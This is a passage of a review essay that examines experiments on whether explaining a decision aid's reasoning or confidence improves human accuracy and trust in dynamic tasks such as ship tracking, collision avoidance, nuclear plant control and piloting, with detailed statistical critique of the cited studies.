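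The figures for wrong advice are particularly imprecise. With an 87% reliable aid and 16 trials, the average person saw about two wrong recommendations, and the statistics that Patton and colleagues report imply that 24 of the 126 people saw none. People given explanations followed wrong advice 6 percentage points more often, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points less to 20 points more. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether explanations make people less or more likely to follow an aid's wrong advice.

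People with explanations made 1.4 more moves per trial, which could easily be chance. If the difference were real, explanations would have improved the advice people got by encouraging them to keep looking, because the aid becomes more reliable with more moves. The vehicle task has no equivalent effect. In both groups, people who made more moves were more accurate, although they may just have been more careful.

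Patton and colleagues also measured the time between moves to see whether people noticed the text. In the group with explanations, people took 1.7 seconds on average over the move before the text first appeared and 2.3 seconds when it appeared. The other group did not slow down significantly when the highlight appeared by itself, so at least some people probably read the text at first. Most adults would need three or four seconds to read the 15-word sentence in full, much longer than the extra 0.6 seconds, but the average could combine people who read all of it with people who read none. The analysis also treated repeated observations from the same person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The timings don't show whether people later ignored the text or kept reading it without benefit.

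The largest difference in accuracy came after people lost the aid. Those who had seen explanations got 50% of the last two trials right, compared with 39% for the others. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 14 more correct answers out of 126. The interval for the difference runs from slight harm to a benefit of more than 20 percentage points, and two trials per person are too few to tell whether the difference is real. If it is, the explanations taught people what hunting and shadowing look like, which might not show while the aid was still pointing at a ship.

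### How large a benefit could the experiment have missed?

The standard error of a difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations, is approximately

√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. With 63 in each, it is 0.18, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.35 on either side of the measured difference.

The benefits this result rules out depend on which group was more accurate, but the text of the 2023 paper gives only the size of the difference. The signs of the test statistics do not reveal the direction, because Patton and colleagues subtracted the groups in one order for trust and in the opposite order for the number of moves. The interval for the benefit is −0.22 to 0.48 if people with explanations did better, and −0.48 to 0.22 if they did worse.

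These ranges can be compared with three estimates of the benefit from other research. Haag's average for one-off decisions with AI systems is 0.09. Tatasciore and colleagues used an estimate of 0.43, from their own earlier vehicle experiments, to plan a new experiment. The largest estimate comes from a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports that this meta-analysis found transparency reduced errors by 0.99 standard deviations.

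| Benefit to accuracy found elsewhere | If people with explanations did better | If they did worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (Haag) | Possible | Possible |
| 0.43 (vehicle experiments) | Possible | Ruled out |
| 0.99 (Sargent and colleagues) | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit, but it provides no evidence against a very small one. Even the very large estimate is uncertain, because Pharmer and colleagues say in one passage that the same meta-analysis found a large benefit to accuracy and in another that the benefit was small to medium.

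The row for the vehicle experiments matters most to the hypothesis that explanations help less in dynamic tasks. Based on the compliance figures, people with explanations seem to have done slightly better, following about 90% of correct recommendations, compared with 89% for people without them. This is only weak evidence, because the calculation uses rounded figures and assumes that the aid was equally reliable for both groups. But if the calculation is right, the hostile-ship result is compatible with a benefit as large as the one in the vehicle task.

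The range looks smaller in percentage points. The comparison between people and the aid implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a difference of 0.13 standard deviations is about 2 points. If that difference favored people with explanations, the interval runs from 3 points worse to 7 points better. In the vehicle experiment with 131 students, accuracy rose by about 4 points.

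The vehicle experiments were also better at detecting small benefits, because each person used both displays and their results could be compared. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that 73 people would give a 95% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.43. Patton and colleagues compared different people, so even 126 participants gave only about a two in three chance of detecting a difference of that size. The same benefit may also be smaller than 0.43 when different people are compared, and so harder to detect, because the figure comes from differences within the same person, which usually vary less than differences between people.

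A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, is somewhat more favourable to the null result. Pharmer and colleagues used Bayes factors in their ship-collision task and found the results about three times as likely if confidence information made no difference as if it made some. A standard Bayes factor calculation for accuracy in the hostile-ship experiment gives odds of about four to one in favour of no difference. But the alternative hypothesis in such a calculation includes many large effects, and most of the evidence is against those. The calculation provides hardly any evidence against a benefit of 2 or 3 points.

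### A dynamic task without a deadline

Patton and colleagues asked for further research to repeat and explain their finding. In their task, evidence arrives over time and the person's own actions change it, which are two of the features that can make a task dynamic.

The ship-tracking task has no deadline, and the ships stay still until the player moves. Players could move at most once a second, but they could study the explanation for as long as they liked before moving, since the instructions for the 2022 experiments explicitly allowed them to wait. They also had no second task. The result therefore cannot show that explanations fail because people are in a hurry or busy with something else. The task differs in this way from navigating a real ship, where other vessels keep moving while the navigator reads.

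The remaining possible cause is the load on memory, which Patton and colleagues consider likely. Memory seems to limit performance in this task, since unaided people in the 2022 experiments did better when the display showed the ships' recent paths. But in the 2023 experiment, the researchers did not measure workload or compare easier and harder versions of the task, so the results cannot show whether a lighter load would have made the explanation useful.

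The study also had no static version of the task. Researchers could make one by showing people a complete record of 15 moves on a single screen, along with the ship the aid had picked. Half the participants would also see the explanation. If the explanation helped them but did not help people playing the usual game, the difference would be due to how the evidence arrived. Such an experiment would need to be large, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. If the true benefit were 0.43 in the static version and zero in the dynamic one, the researchers would need about 170 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

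Without that comparison, the best available contrast is with the vehicle task, which differs in several other ways. The most important may be the kind of mistake the aid makes. Short distinguishes between errors that come from predicting a noisy world and errors in the algorithm's calculations, which a user might catch by looking at the underlying data. The vehicle aid miscalculated, and its detailed display let users see where. The ship aid counts correctly but can highlight a harmless ship whose moves match by coincidence. The explanation may then state accurately that this ship has matched 10 of the last 14 moves, and the only warning is that the count is a little low. A static version of the same explanation might therefore have failed too.

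The tasks also differed in feedback, because students in the vehicle task learned whether each recommendation had been right, while people in the ship task learned only whether their own answer was right. If they followed the aid and were marked wrong, they could not tell whether it had picked the wrong ship or they had named the wrong behaviour. This made it harder to discover, for example, that a low count was a reason for doubt.

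### Novices, two behaviours and a line of text

Patton and colleagues point out that their participants had no naval experience. An intelligence officer who watches radar tracks for a living might follow the ships with less effort and have more attention left for an explanation, but might also need the explanation less.

The task included only two hostile behaviours, and one of the six ships always showed one of them. On a real radar screen, most traffic is harmless, and the operator must first decide whether there is any threat. Explanations might be more useful for that decision than for choosing among six ships when one is known to be hostile, but the experiment could not test this.

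The last limitation is the placement of the text. Patton and colleagues put it below the ships, close to the arrow buttons, where it would be easy to see and would not clutter the area around the ships. Afterwards they were less sure about this choice. Reading the text took some effort, and they suspect that people may have looked at it once and decided it was not worth looking at again.

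## Does it matter whether the explanation comes before the task or during it?

If people will not read a line of text during a task, a designer can explain the aid beforehand. Pharmer and colleagues gave people information at both times in a task about avoiding collisions at sea. In their first experiment, they told students beforehand which factors the aid would weigh. In the second, some students also saw during the task how confident the aid was in each recommendation. Students in the first experiment followed some of the aid's advice more often than students in an earlier study had, but the confidence figures in the second made no clear difference. The experiments differed in much more than timing, so these results do not establish that it is better to explain early.

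### One collision course

The student steers one of two ships on converging courses. The ships may be meeting, crossing, or one overtaking the other, and random variation makes their paths harder to predict. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade recommends turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then has 8 seconds to pause the scene and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. The choice is final once the scene resumes. Six seconds later, the student gets a score based on how widely the ships missed each other (safety), how little they strayed from their original course (efficiency), and whether they followed the navigation rules. Each student completed 40 scenarios, 32 of which called for a turn.

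The students learned two rules from the international collision regulations. A ship approaching from another ship's left must give way, and it should pass behind the other ship, which usually means turning right. Sometimes a left turn across the other ship's bow leaves more room, and the aid may then recommend that turn even though it breaks the second rule.

This task is dynamic in two ways, because the scene changes while the student watches and there is a deadline. The deadline may be milder than it sounds, since the ships stand still during the pause. But the student acts only once in each scenario, so no action changes the evidence for a later decision, and there is no second task. In the hostile-ship task, by contrast, players had no deadline but produced the evidence through their own moves.

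### Telling people what the aid considers

In the earlier study (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020), the aid weighed only safety and efficiency, and students often refused its advice to turn left. For the first new experiment, Pharmer and colleagues added the navigation rules to the aid's calculation and told 72 students about the change.

The aid now gives each possible turn a penalty between 0 and 1 for each of the three factors, adds them up, and recommends the turn with the lower total. For example, a left turn might score 0.1 for safety, 0.2 for efficiency and 1 for breaking the rules, a total of 1.3. If a right turn scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0, a total of 1.5, the aid recommends turning left. Students knew the three factors but not the formula.

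Students complied 82% of the time when the aid correctly recommended a right turn. They complied 61% of the time when it correctly recommended a left turn, compared with 48% in the earlier study. Pharmer and colleagues argue that students who knew the aid took the rules into account could assume there was a good reason when its advice went against them. This is plausible, because students without that information cannot tell whether the aid took the rule into account at all.

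The difference of 13 points is too large to be chance, but the explanation may not have caused it, because the aid itself had also changed. Breaking the rules now carried a penalty, so the new aid recommended a left turn only when the advantages in safety and efficiency outweighed that penalty. Students may have found these larger advantages easier to see for themselves, in which case compliance would have risen even if nobody had told them about the new calculation. The score had also changed to reward students for keeping to the rules. The first report of the experiment, Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues' *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance* (2021), attributes the increase in compliance to the new algorithm. Only the 2025 paper presents the change as a form of transparency.

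Compliance can also differ by this much between groups of students who receive the same explanation. In the second experiment, everyone again learned beforehand that the aid considered the rules, and compliance with advice to turn left was 70%. That is 9 points higher than in the first experiment, even though the aid was less reliable.

Even the 48% figure is uncertain, because Pharmer and colleagues report it in their results but give 63% for the same study in their introduction. If 63% were right, there would be no increase to explain. The lower figure is more likely to be correct, because it fits better with the overall compliance they report for that study (66% in one place and 71% in another), assuming the aid recommended left and right about equally often.

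The paper's conclusions about safety also conflict. It first concludes that the ships passed farther apart than in the earlier study, and later that the distances were equivalent. Students followed 68% of the wrong advice, down from 85% in the earlier study, but they followed only 72% of the correct advice, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Each student saw only four wrong recommendations to turn.

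In a simple controlled test, all participants would have the same aid and the same scoring, but only half would be told that the aid accounts for the rules.

### Showing confidence with each recommendation

The second experiment did make a controlled comparison, but of a different kind of information. All 56 students saw the same recommendations, and half also saw a percentage beside each one, which the researchers described as the aid's confidence that the recommended manoeuvre was the best. The aid was right in 24 of the 32 scenarios that called for a turn (75%), compared with 87.5% in the first experiment.

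| Measure | Confidence shown | Not shown | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed overall | 75.3% | 72.2% | 0.32 |
| Correct advice to turn followed | 76.2% | 74.5% | 0.31 |
| Wrong advice to turn followed | 60.6% | 51.3% | 0.45 |
| Miss distance when advice to turn was correct (pixels) | 50.0 | 47.8 | 0.34 |
| Miss distance when advised to stay on course (pixels) | 38.9 | 40.4 | 0.31 |

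None of these differences was statistically significant. Trust was slightly lower among students who saw the percentages (7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1), but that difference was not significant either. Pharmer and colleagues had expected trust, compliance and safety all to improve. They first published the result as *When Transparency Fails* (2022), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

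The largest difference is that students who saw the percentages followed more of the wrong advice. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 percentage points less to 26 points more, so confidence information could have made misuse considerably worse without the experiment detecting it.

### What a Bayes factor of 0.3 means

The Bayes factor of 0.32 for overall compliance favours no effect by about three to one (1 ÷ 0.32 = 3.1), but it does not mean that the chance of an effect is 32%. To get a probability, one also needs to know how likely an effect seemed before the experiment. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, give the relation:

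odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor.

A reader who started out thinking an effect and no effect equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 76%. If the favourable reviews had led that reader to think an effect three times as likely as no effect, the two should now seem about equally likely.

*Early stopping in clinical PET studies*, a paper on medical imaging, classifies a Bayes factor between 1/10 and 1/3 as moderate evidence for no effect, and one between 1/3 and 1 as weak or negligible. On this scale, the evidence for no effect is only just moderate for overall compliance, and weak for wrong advice and for miss distance after correct advice.

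The answer also depends on what "some effect" means. Pawel and colleagues point out that researchers who assume different effects will get different Bayes factors from the same data. The table therefore compares no benefit with one specific benefit at a time, using the miss distances after correct advice. Students with confidence information did 0.20 standard deviations better on this measure. The calculation assumes 28 students in each group and uses a normal approximation.

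| Assumed benefit, in standard deviations | What the miss distances favour |
|---|---|
| 0.09 (Haag's average for AI explanations) | The benefit, by 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.43 (vehicle experiments) | No benefit, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.99 (Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis) | No benefit, by about 60 to 1 |

The experiment provides strong evidence against a huge improvement in safety, but almost no evidence about whether there was a moderate one. With groups this small, it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a benefit of 0.43.

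This null result does not by itself confirm the one from the hostile-ship task, because two small studies can easily both find nothing significant even when there is an effect. Pawel and colleagues re-examined 15 null results from a project that repeated experiments in cancer biology. The project had counted 11 of them as successfully replicated because neither the original nor the repeat found a significant effect. Pawel and colleagues found that only one of the 15 had a Bayes factor of more than 3 in favour of no effect in both the original and the repeat.

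### Harder problems and lower compliance

Pharmer and colleagues also varied how hard the problems were. If the ships would pass far apart without any action, the better way to turn is fairly obvious. If they are heading almost straight for each other, left and right look about equally good. The researchers made the aid err more often on these harder problems, as a real one probably would, and lowered its stated confidence to match.

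| Problems | Number | Advice that was right | Confidence shown | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Moderate | 11 | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 58% | 65–69% | 64% |

They had predicted that people would rely more on the aid for problems they found hard, but compliance fell. They think students learned from feedback that the aid often failed on hard problems, and so trusted it less. If so, the students adjusted in the right direction but not by enough, because the aid's reliability dropped by 42 percentage points from easy to hard problems and compliance dropped by only 16.

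The data do not show that trust was the cause. Students rated their trust once, at the end, so there are no separate ratings for easy and hard problems. Students who trusted the aid more tended to follow it more, but differences in trust accounted for less than half of the variation in compliance in both experiments.

Compliance could also fall with difficulty for a simpler reason, unrelated to trust. In this task, a student complies by making the turn that the aid recommended, whether or not the advice had any influence. A student who ignored the aid completely would usually see the right answer on easy problems, and so would usually agree with correct advice. On hard problems, the same student would be close to guessing and would agree less often. This could also explain why students followed less of the *correct* advice on hard problems than on moderate ones. To separate the two explanations,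 researchers would need to know what each student would have done without the aid.

Patton found a hint of the opposite pattern in the harder version of the hostile-ship task, where players could choose whether to switch the aid on. They switched it on in 52% of trials with 5 other ships and 63% of trials with 20, although its reliability fell from 89% to 62%. The evidence is weak because the difference across the four difficulty levels was not significant. But switching an aid on is a more direct sign of wanting help than happening to agree with it. People may want more help with a harder problem and still follow less of the advice.

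### Timing or type of information?

Pharmer and colleagues gave general information about the aid's reasoning before the task, and specific information about its confidence during the task. They did not test giving reasons during the task or confidence figures beforehand. If only the information given beforehand helped, the cause could be its timing, its content, or the fact that it was general rather than about a particular recommendation.

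Both groups in the second experiment had received the explanation beforehand, so the experiment tested whether confidence figures add anything for people who already know which factors the aid uses. It also cannot show that information given during a task is useless.

Confidence labels also failed to improve decisions in Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle task, where the evidence stayed the same, so the moving ships may not have caused the null result either. That task also had a time limit, of 25 seconds a mission, so the deadline could still be a cause. A more basic problem is that even low-confidence advice was right more often than not in both tasks, so a person with no idea what to choose would still do best to follow it. The collision aid's percentages also understated how much its reliability varied. It showed no more than 80% confidence on easy problems, where it was always right,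 and at least 65% on hard ones, where it was right 58% of the time. A student who took the numbers literally would have had little reason to treat easy and hard problems differently.

An explanation given beforehand is still practical for dynamic tasks, because users can take it in before the task starts and it does not go out of date as the situation changes. It suits a simple fact that applies to every recommendation, such as that the aid takes the navigation rules into account. But users cannot tell from such a fact which recommendation is wrong, so it is more likely to change how often they follow the aid than how well they choose when to follow it. Its value may also depend on what users already believe. These students had learned the rules only minutes earlier, whereas a licensed navigator has applied them for years and may need a better reason to turn left.

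To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to give two groups the same kind of reason at different times. One group could learn before the task that the aid sometimes overrides the rules when passing behind would be less safe. The other could see a short message saying this only when the aid recommends a left turn, after the 8 seconds have started.

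## Do trained operators in realistic simulators benefit?

Trained operators sometimes benefit from explanations. Licensed nuclear operators responded to faults faster when their displays showed what the plant's automatic equipment was doing. Ship's navigators understood a self-steering system better when they could see the reasons for its actions, although they needed more time to take in the display. Other displays made no clear difference to professionals, and one may have led nuclear operators to check the plant less often.

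In most of these studies, the automation acts by itself while a person supervises it and steps in when necessary. A decision aid only recommends actions, so the results are indirect evidence about explanations for such aids. The advantage of these studies is that most participants already knew the job, or at least the vehicle.

### What the nuclear crews could see

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the controls and behaviour of an entire nuclear plant.

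The first two experiments were about small automatic devices spread throughout the plant. An interlock, for example, stops a pump or valve from operating unless certain conditions hold. A controller keeps a quantity such as a water level near its target, and a protection shuts equipment down before damage occurs. An ordinary display may show only the result of these actions. If an operator opens a valve and it closes again, the valve may be broken or an interlock may have closed it as designed, and the operator should respond differently in each case.

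The transparent displays showed this automatic activity next to the component it affected. Operators could also open separate displays to follow controllers and automatic programs in detail, and they received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with this information found the task less complex and responded faster to minor and major faults. They also detected more deviations from normal operation and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence.

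One comparison in the second experiment comes close to a test of explanations. Some of the spoken feedback named only the equipment that had failed, and some also gave the cause. Operators rated their own situation awareness higher when they heard the cause than when they heard only what had failed or heard nothing. In the first experiment, where the feedback never included causes, transparency did not improve these ratings. However, van de Merwe and colleagues warn that the questionnaire may measure confidence more than awareness.

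In the third experiment, a single automated system carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. The crew monitored it and took over if it was interrupted. Without extra displays, they had to work out what the system was doing from the plant's readings. Two transparent displays showed which part of the sequence was running, what the system had done, what it would do next, and any alerts.

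This time the crews did not achieve more of their goals, report less workload or show better awareness with the transparent displays. They also detected fewer deviations and checked the plant's information less often.

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency can make up for the hidden influence of local devices, but that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to automation that behaves more like an independent agent. This is a reasonable reading, but the third experiment also differed from the earlier ones in several other ways. In the earlier experiments, much of the useful information was beside the pump or valve it concerned. The start-up system in the third had separate displays, so operators had to look away from the plant to read them. The crews' role also changed from running the plant to watching the system run it.

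There may also have been less for the extra displays to reveal, because licensed operators know how to judge a plant from its temperatures, pressures and flows, and these readings already showed the results of the system's work. The displays showed the system's progress through its list of actions. A crew watching this list might have felt well informed while missing a drifting pressure, which would explain why they detected fewer deviations. Researchers could test whether the displays' location was the problem by showing the start-up system's next action beside the relevant pump instead of on a separate screen.

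Hidden automation can have far worse effects than slow responses. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which had a function called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Emails between the developers and the regulator show that the developers deliberately designed MCAS to work unseen. Nothing in the cockpit was designed to show the pilots that it was acting, which is more basic information than the reasons for a recommendation.

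### An extra panel for Army pilots

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report from November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They recommend that displays for Army pilots hide the automation's workings by default and reveal them only on request or at quiet times. But their figures do not support much of this advice.

The 24 pilots averaged about 2,600 hours of flying experience. The simulation ran on an ordinary desktop computer and was much simpler than a cockpit. The pilots did four tasks at once: pressing buttons when warning lights came on, retuning a radio when they heard their callsign, keeping a drifting circle on a target, and switching pumps to keep two fuel tanks near a set level. An automated system could take over any of these tasks and would score about 80% on it (85% for the drifting circle), similar to or slightly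 better than a novice.

The system estimated each pilot's workload from the tasks active at the time, not from the heart rate and eye movements that the researchers also recorded. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the system turned a switch on the screen red to suggest automating a task. When it fell below a lower threshold, the system showed a green switch to suggest taking a task back. In half of the sessions, the pilot decided whether to follow these suggestions, so the system was a decision aid in the strict sense. In the other half, the system made the changes itself. Each pilot did four 10-minute sessions, one of each kind with a transparent display and one of each kind without it.

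The transparent display was an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the two thresholds. It also let pilots change some of the ways the system made decisions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing the system's reasons from the effect of being able to adjust its settings.

Vogl and colleagues combined ten measures of workload, including ratings, pupil size and performance, and found that the panel made a significant difference (*p* = 0.002). The panel accounted for about 35% of the variation left after allowing for other differences (η² = 0.35). They interpret this as an increase in workload that made pilots worse at multitasking. The table shows the averages behind this conclusion, and higher scores mean better performance.

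| Measure | Pilot decided, no panel | Pilot decided, panel | System decided, no panel | System decided, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Warning-light score | 66.6 | 67.3 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Radio score | 61.7 | 76.7 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Workload rating after the session (0–100) | 61.8 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.2 |
| Comprehension questions | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
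| Projection questions | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Vogl and colleagues' table shows the three performance scores as negative numbers, and they note that they reversed these scores so that higher values would always mean more workload. With the minus signs removed, as above, the scores show that pilots multitasked better and responded better to the warning lights when they had the panel. These were the only two of the ten workload measures on which the panel by itself made a significant difference. Pilots' ratings of their workload hardly changed. The supposed harm to performance was therefore an improvement, unless the note about reversed scores is wrong.

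The conclusions about situation awareness have a similar problem. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked pilots about the current state of the display, what had been happening and what would happen next. According to the report's text, pilots were better at comprehension and projection (predicting what would happen next) without the panel. The averages are consistent with this for comprehension, but they show that pilots were better at projection with the panel, by a large and statistically significant margin.

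The average comprehension score fell by 0.13 when the system made changes by itself, but by only 0.03 when pilots decided. The panel may also have been more useful to pilots who had a decision to make, since their radio scores were 15 points higher with it, whereas scores were 7 points lower with it when the system decided. That pattern was not quite significant after correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.069). It would fit the vehicle experiments, in which extra information improved accuracy mainly when people had a recommendation to assess.

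Some of the questions also had little to do with flying. One comprehension question was about which tasks the system had automated in the previous round, and one projection question was about how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. A pilot who gets these wrong may still know everything needed to control the aircraft.

The panel had no significant effect on trust (*p* = 0.098). Who made the decision mattered more. When the system had to ask pilots first, they spent less time watching the tasks it had taken over, which Vogl and colleagues treat as a sign of trust.

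### Navigators supervising a ship that steers itself

The most relevant maritime study is *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship away from other vessels and shallow water. They created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four versions of the display that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

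Navigators had better situation awareness when the display was more transparent, and their workload did not increase. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful about using such displays when time is short. A few extra seconds may matter little to someone supervising a ship several miles from the nearest danger, but they would have used up much of the 8 seconds students had in the ship-collision task.

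In complex traffic, navigators had worse situation awareness, reported more workload and needed more time, whatever the display showed. The exception was comprehension, the second level of situation awareness, because navigators with a more transparent display still understood the system's reasoning. This suggests that people can sometimes use an explanation even in a demanding situation.

Part of this benefit is unsurprising, because people who can see a system's reasoning should be better at describing it. The experiment shows that navigators could read and understand the display, but not that they would notice a dangerous decision and take over in time to prevent a collision.

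The design of the display may also have contributed. For *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes this experiment, 11 navigators first took part in observations and interviews about the information they use to avoid collisions. Five navigators then helped develop the display in workshops, so its content came from the decisions that navigators actually make. By contrast, the line of text in the hostile-ship task showed a count that the aid already used internally.

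*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) found a less consistent benefit. Nautical students and licensed navigators used a simulated collision-avoidance system with several optional layers of labels, diagrams and simulations. They preferred the layers that helped them foresee what would happen next. But adding layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions. This could defeat the purpose of having a supervisor, because a navigator who watches a persuasive simulation of the planned route may feel less need to consider whether another route would be safer.

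### Drivers and naval teams

Drivers of partly automated cars face a similar but more extreme problem. In conditional automation, the car drives itself and the person may do something else, but must take over when the car reaches its limits. In a 2024 study, Michael Gerber and colleagues tested ways of keeping such drivers aware of the road. The driver-monitoring company Seeing Machines helped carry out the study and summarises it in *Evaluating Head-Up Display Designs for Conditional Automated Driving*.

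Drivers in a high-fidelity simulator watched entertaining videos while the car drove. One design showed the car's level of uncertainty in a bar beside the video. Another paused the video when the situation became uncertain, and a third did both. All three designs gave confidence information without explaining why the car was uncertain.

The confidence bar alone made things worse. Drivers looked at it but did not respond by checking their surroundings. Pauses led them to divide their attention between the video and the road, and pauses combined with the bar did so even more. The designs did not differ in how much drivers remembered of the video or how usable they found the display. The confidence information distracted drivers on its own, but it seems to have helped when an interruption gave them a reason and an opportunity to act on it. However, the study measured where drivers looked, and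 the researchers leave open whether looking at the road more often would make them take over sooner or more safely.

Explaining an aid's weaknesses beforehand or in conversation is another option, but it did not work well in *The Burden of Communication* (2020). In a simulated navy task, two-person teams classified contacts, the ships or aircraft that appear on a display, to build a picture of their surroundings. They worked with or without automated support. The researchers gave no explicit explanation of the automation's limits in one experiment and described them aloud in another.

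Teams classified fewer contacts when they had the automation, and fewer still when they had also heard about its limits. The extra information may have confused them, or they may have changed their priorities, perhaps sensibly. A team that knows where the automation goes wrong might spend longer on each doubtful contact, classifying fewer but making fewer mistakes. The number of classifications alone cannot show which explanation is right.

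The evidence for the explanation's effect also comes from comparing two separate experiments, so other differences between them could have caused the effect. Like the students in the ship-collision task, the teams received general information but no reasons for particular recommendations.

### Controllers who would solve the problem differently

Air traffic control is a better setting for testing decision aids, because software can propose a way to keep two aircraft apart and leave the decision to the controller. Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of transparency on the acceptance of automated resolution advisories*, write that giving the automation more authority could reduce controllers' workload and let them handle more traffic, as long as people and software coordinate well.

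*Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* describes an experiment with 16 people in two groups. One group's display explicitly showed the variables behind the automation's advice, while the other group could infer them from their display. Both groups could preview the proposed solution and compare it with their own. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the advice or in their workload.

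This is weak evidence that explanations make no difference. If there were eight people in each group, the experiment had only about a one in eight chance of detecting a benefit of 0.43 standard deviations, the estimate from the vehicle experiments. An 80% chance would have required a true difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. The experiment also compared reasons that people could read directly with reasons that they could work out, so neither group entirely lacked an explanation. A preview may have made both kinds of explanation less necessary.

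Controllers may also refuse advice that they understand. According to *Automation transparency and personalized decision support*, a controller may reject an aid because they cannot tell what it is doing and why, or because they would solve the problem differently. For example, if two aircraft are converging and the aid proposes turning the northern one left, a controller who prefers to turn the southern one right may read the explanation, agree that the proposal is safe, and still reject it. An explanation would help only a controller who was puzzled by the advice.

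Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli tested a machine-learning aid with 34 air traffic controllers, varying how transparent its advice was and how closely it matched the controller's own way of resolving conflicts. The match affected how well controllers resolved conflicts and how they responded to the advice. So for people with established methods, the content of a recommendation can matter regardless of what the display shows about how it was produced. Students who have just learned a task have fewer methods of their own that the advice could contradict.

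### Supervising a system and judging its advice

These studies differ so much in what they showed people, and in what they measured, that averaging them would make little sense.

| Study | Participants | What the display or briefing revealed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skraaning and Jamieson, experiments 1 and 2 | Licensed nuclear crews | What local devices were doing, sometimes with causes | Faster responses and better detection of deviations |
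| Skraaning and Jamieson, experiment 3 | Licensed nuclear crews | Progress and plans of a start-up system | No clear benefit, and fewer deviations detected |
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 Army pilots | Workload estimates, thresholds and settings | Conclusions conflict with several of the averages |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 navigators | Decisions, plans, reasons and input data | Better understanding, but slower |
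| Madsen and colleagues | Nautical students and navigators | Labels, diagrams and simulations | Uneven effects on awareness, and more passive decisions |
| Seeing Machines | Drivers | The car's uncertainty | Distraction from the bar alone, more attention to the road with pauses |
| *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* | 16 people | The aid's variables, shown or implied | No significant difference |
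| *The Burden of Communication* | Two-person teams | The automation's limits | Fewer contacts classified |

Transparency helped in the first two nuclear experiments, so it does not generally fail in dynamic tasks. A nuclear plant changes by itself and in response to the crew's actions, and faults need a prompt response. The third experiment had the same kind of changing situation but found no benefit, so something else must explain the different results.

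The benefit also extends beyond nuclear plants. Van de Merwe and colleagues' review includes two studies in which people supervised unmanned aircraft, steered them around hazards, and looked for items of interest at the target area. The aircraft displayed their flight paths or sent messages in ordinary language about what they could still do without help. With this information, people had better situation awareness and less workload, and there was some evidence that they avoided hazards sooner and found more items. The evidence changed during the task, hazards required a quick response, and a second task competed for attention.

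But a supervisor and the user of a decision aid need different information. A supervisor has to find out what the system is doing and whether to step in. The lowest level of transparency, which shows the system's present state and next action, may be enough for that. It is quick to read, and without it the supervisor has to infer what the system is doing from its behaviour. People in the hostile-ship task could already see what the aid recommended. They needed to know whether the recommendation was right, which is harder to convey in a sentence and slower to check.

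This distinction helps explain why adding reasons often achieves less than showing what the automation is doing. In one study from the review, people watched a robot follow a track and put it back when it strayed. The robot reported that it had detected an obstacle and was turning, and it told some people that it was turning to avoid a collision. The added reason did not improve their awareness, presumably because they could guess why a robot would turn away from an obstacle.

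More levels of information do not reliably produce more benefit either. Skraaning and colleagues examined the tests of the SAT model and found that performance sometimes improved from one level to the next, as the model predicts, and sometimes did not. They considered it too early to accept the model as a guide for designing displays, partly because studies had applied its levels so inconsistently.

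Little research with professionals has tested whether explanations in the narrow sense, meaning the reasons for a recommendation, help less when the situation is changing. Two studies come close to testing this, and both favour explanations. Nuclear operators felt better informed when they heard why equipment had failed, and navigators understood a system's reasoning better when they could see it. Neither study measured how often people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice.

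A suitable aid for testing this is under development. Skraaning and colleagues describe computerised support systems for nuclear operators at Idaho National Laboratory, which diagnose faults and recommend actions but leave the crew to carry them out. They see how much operators need to understand about such a system's logic as a key question. Researchers could give licensed crews the same recommendations with and without reasons during a simulated fault, and include a few wrong ones.

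### Do experts gain more than novices?

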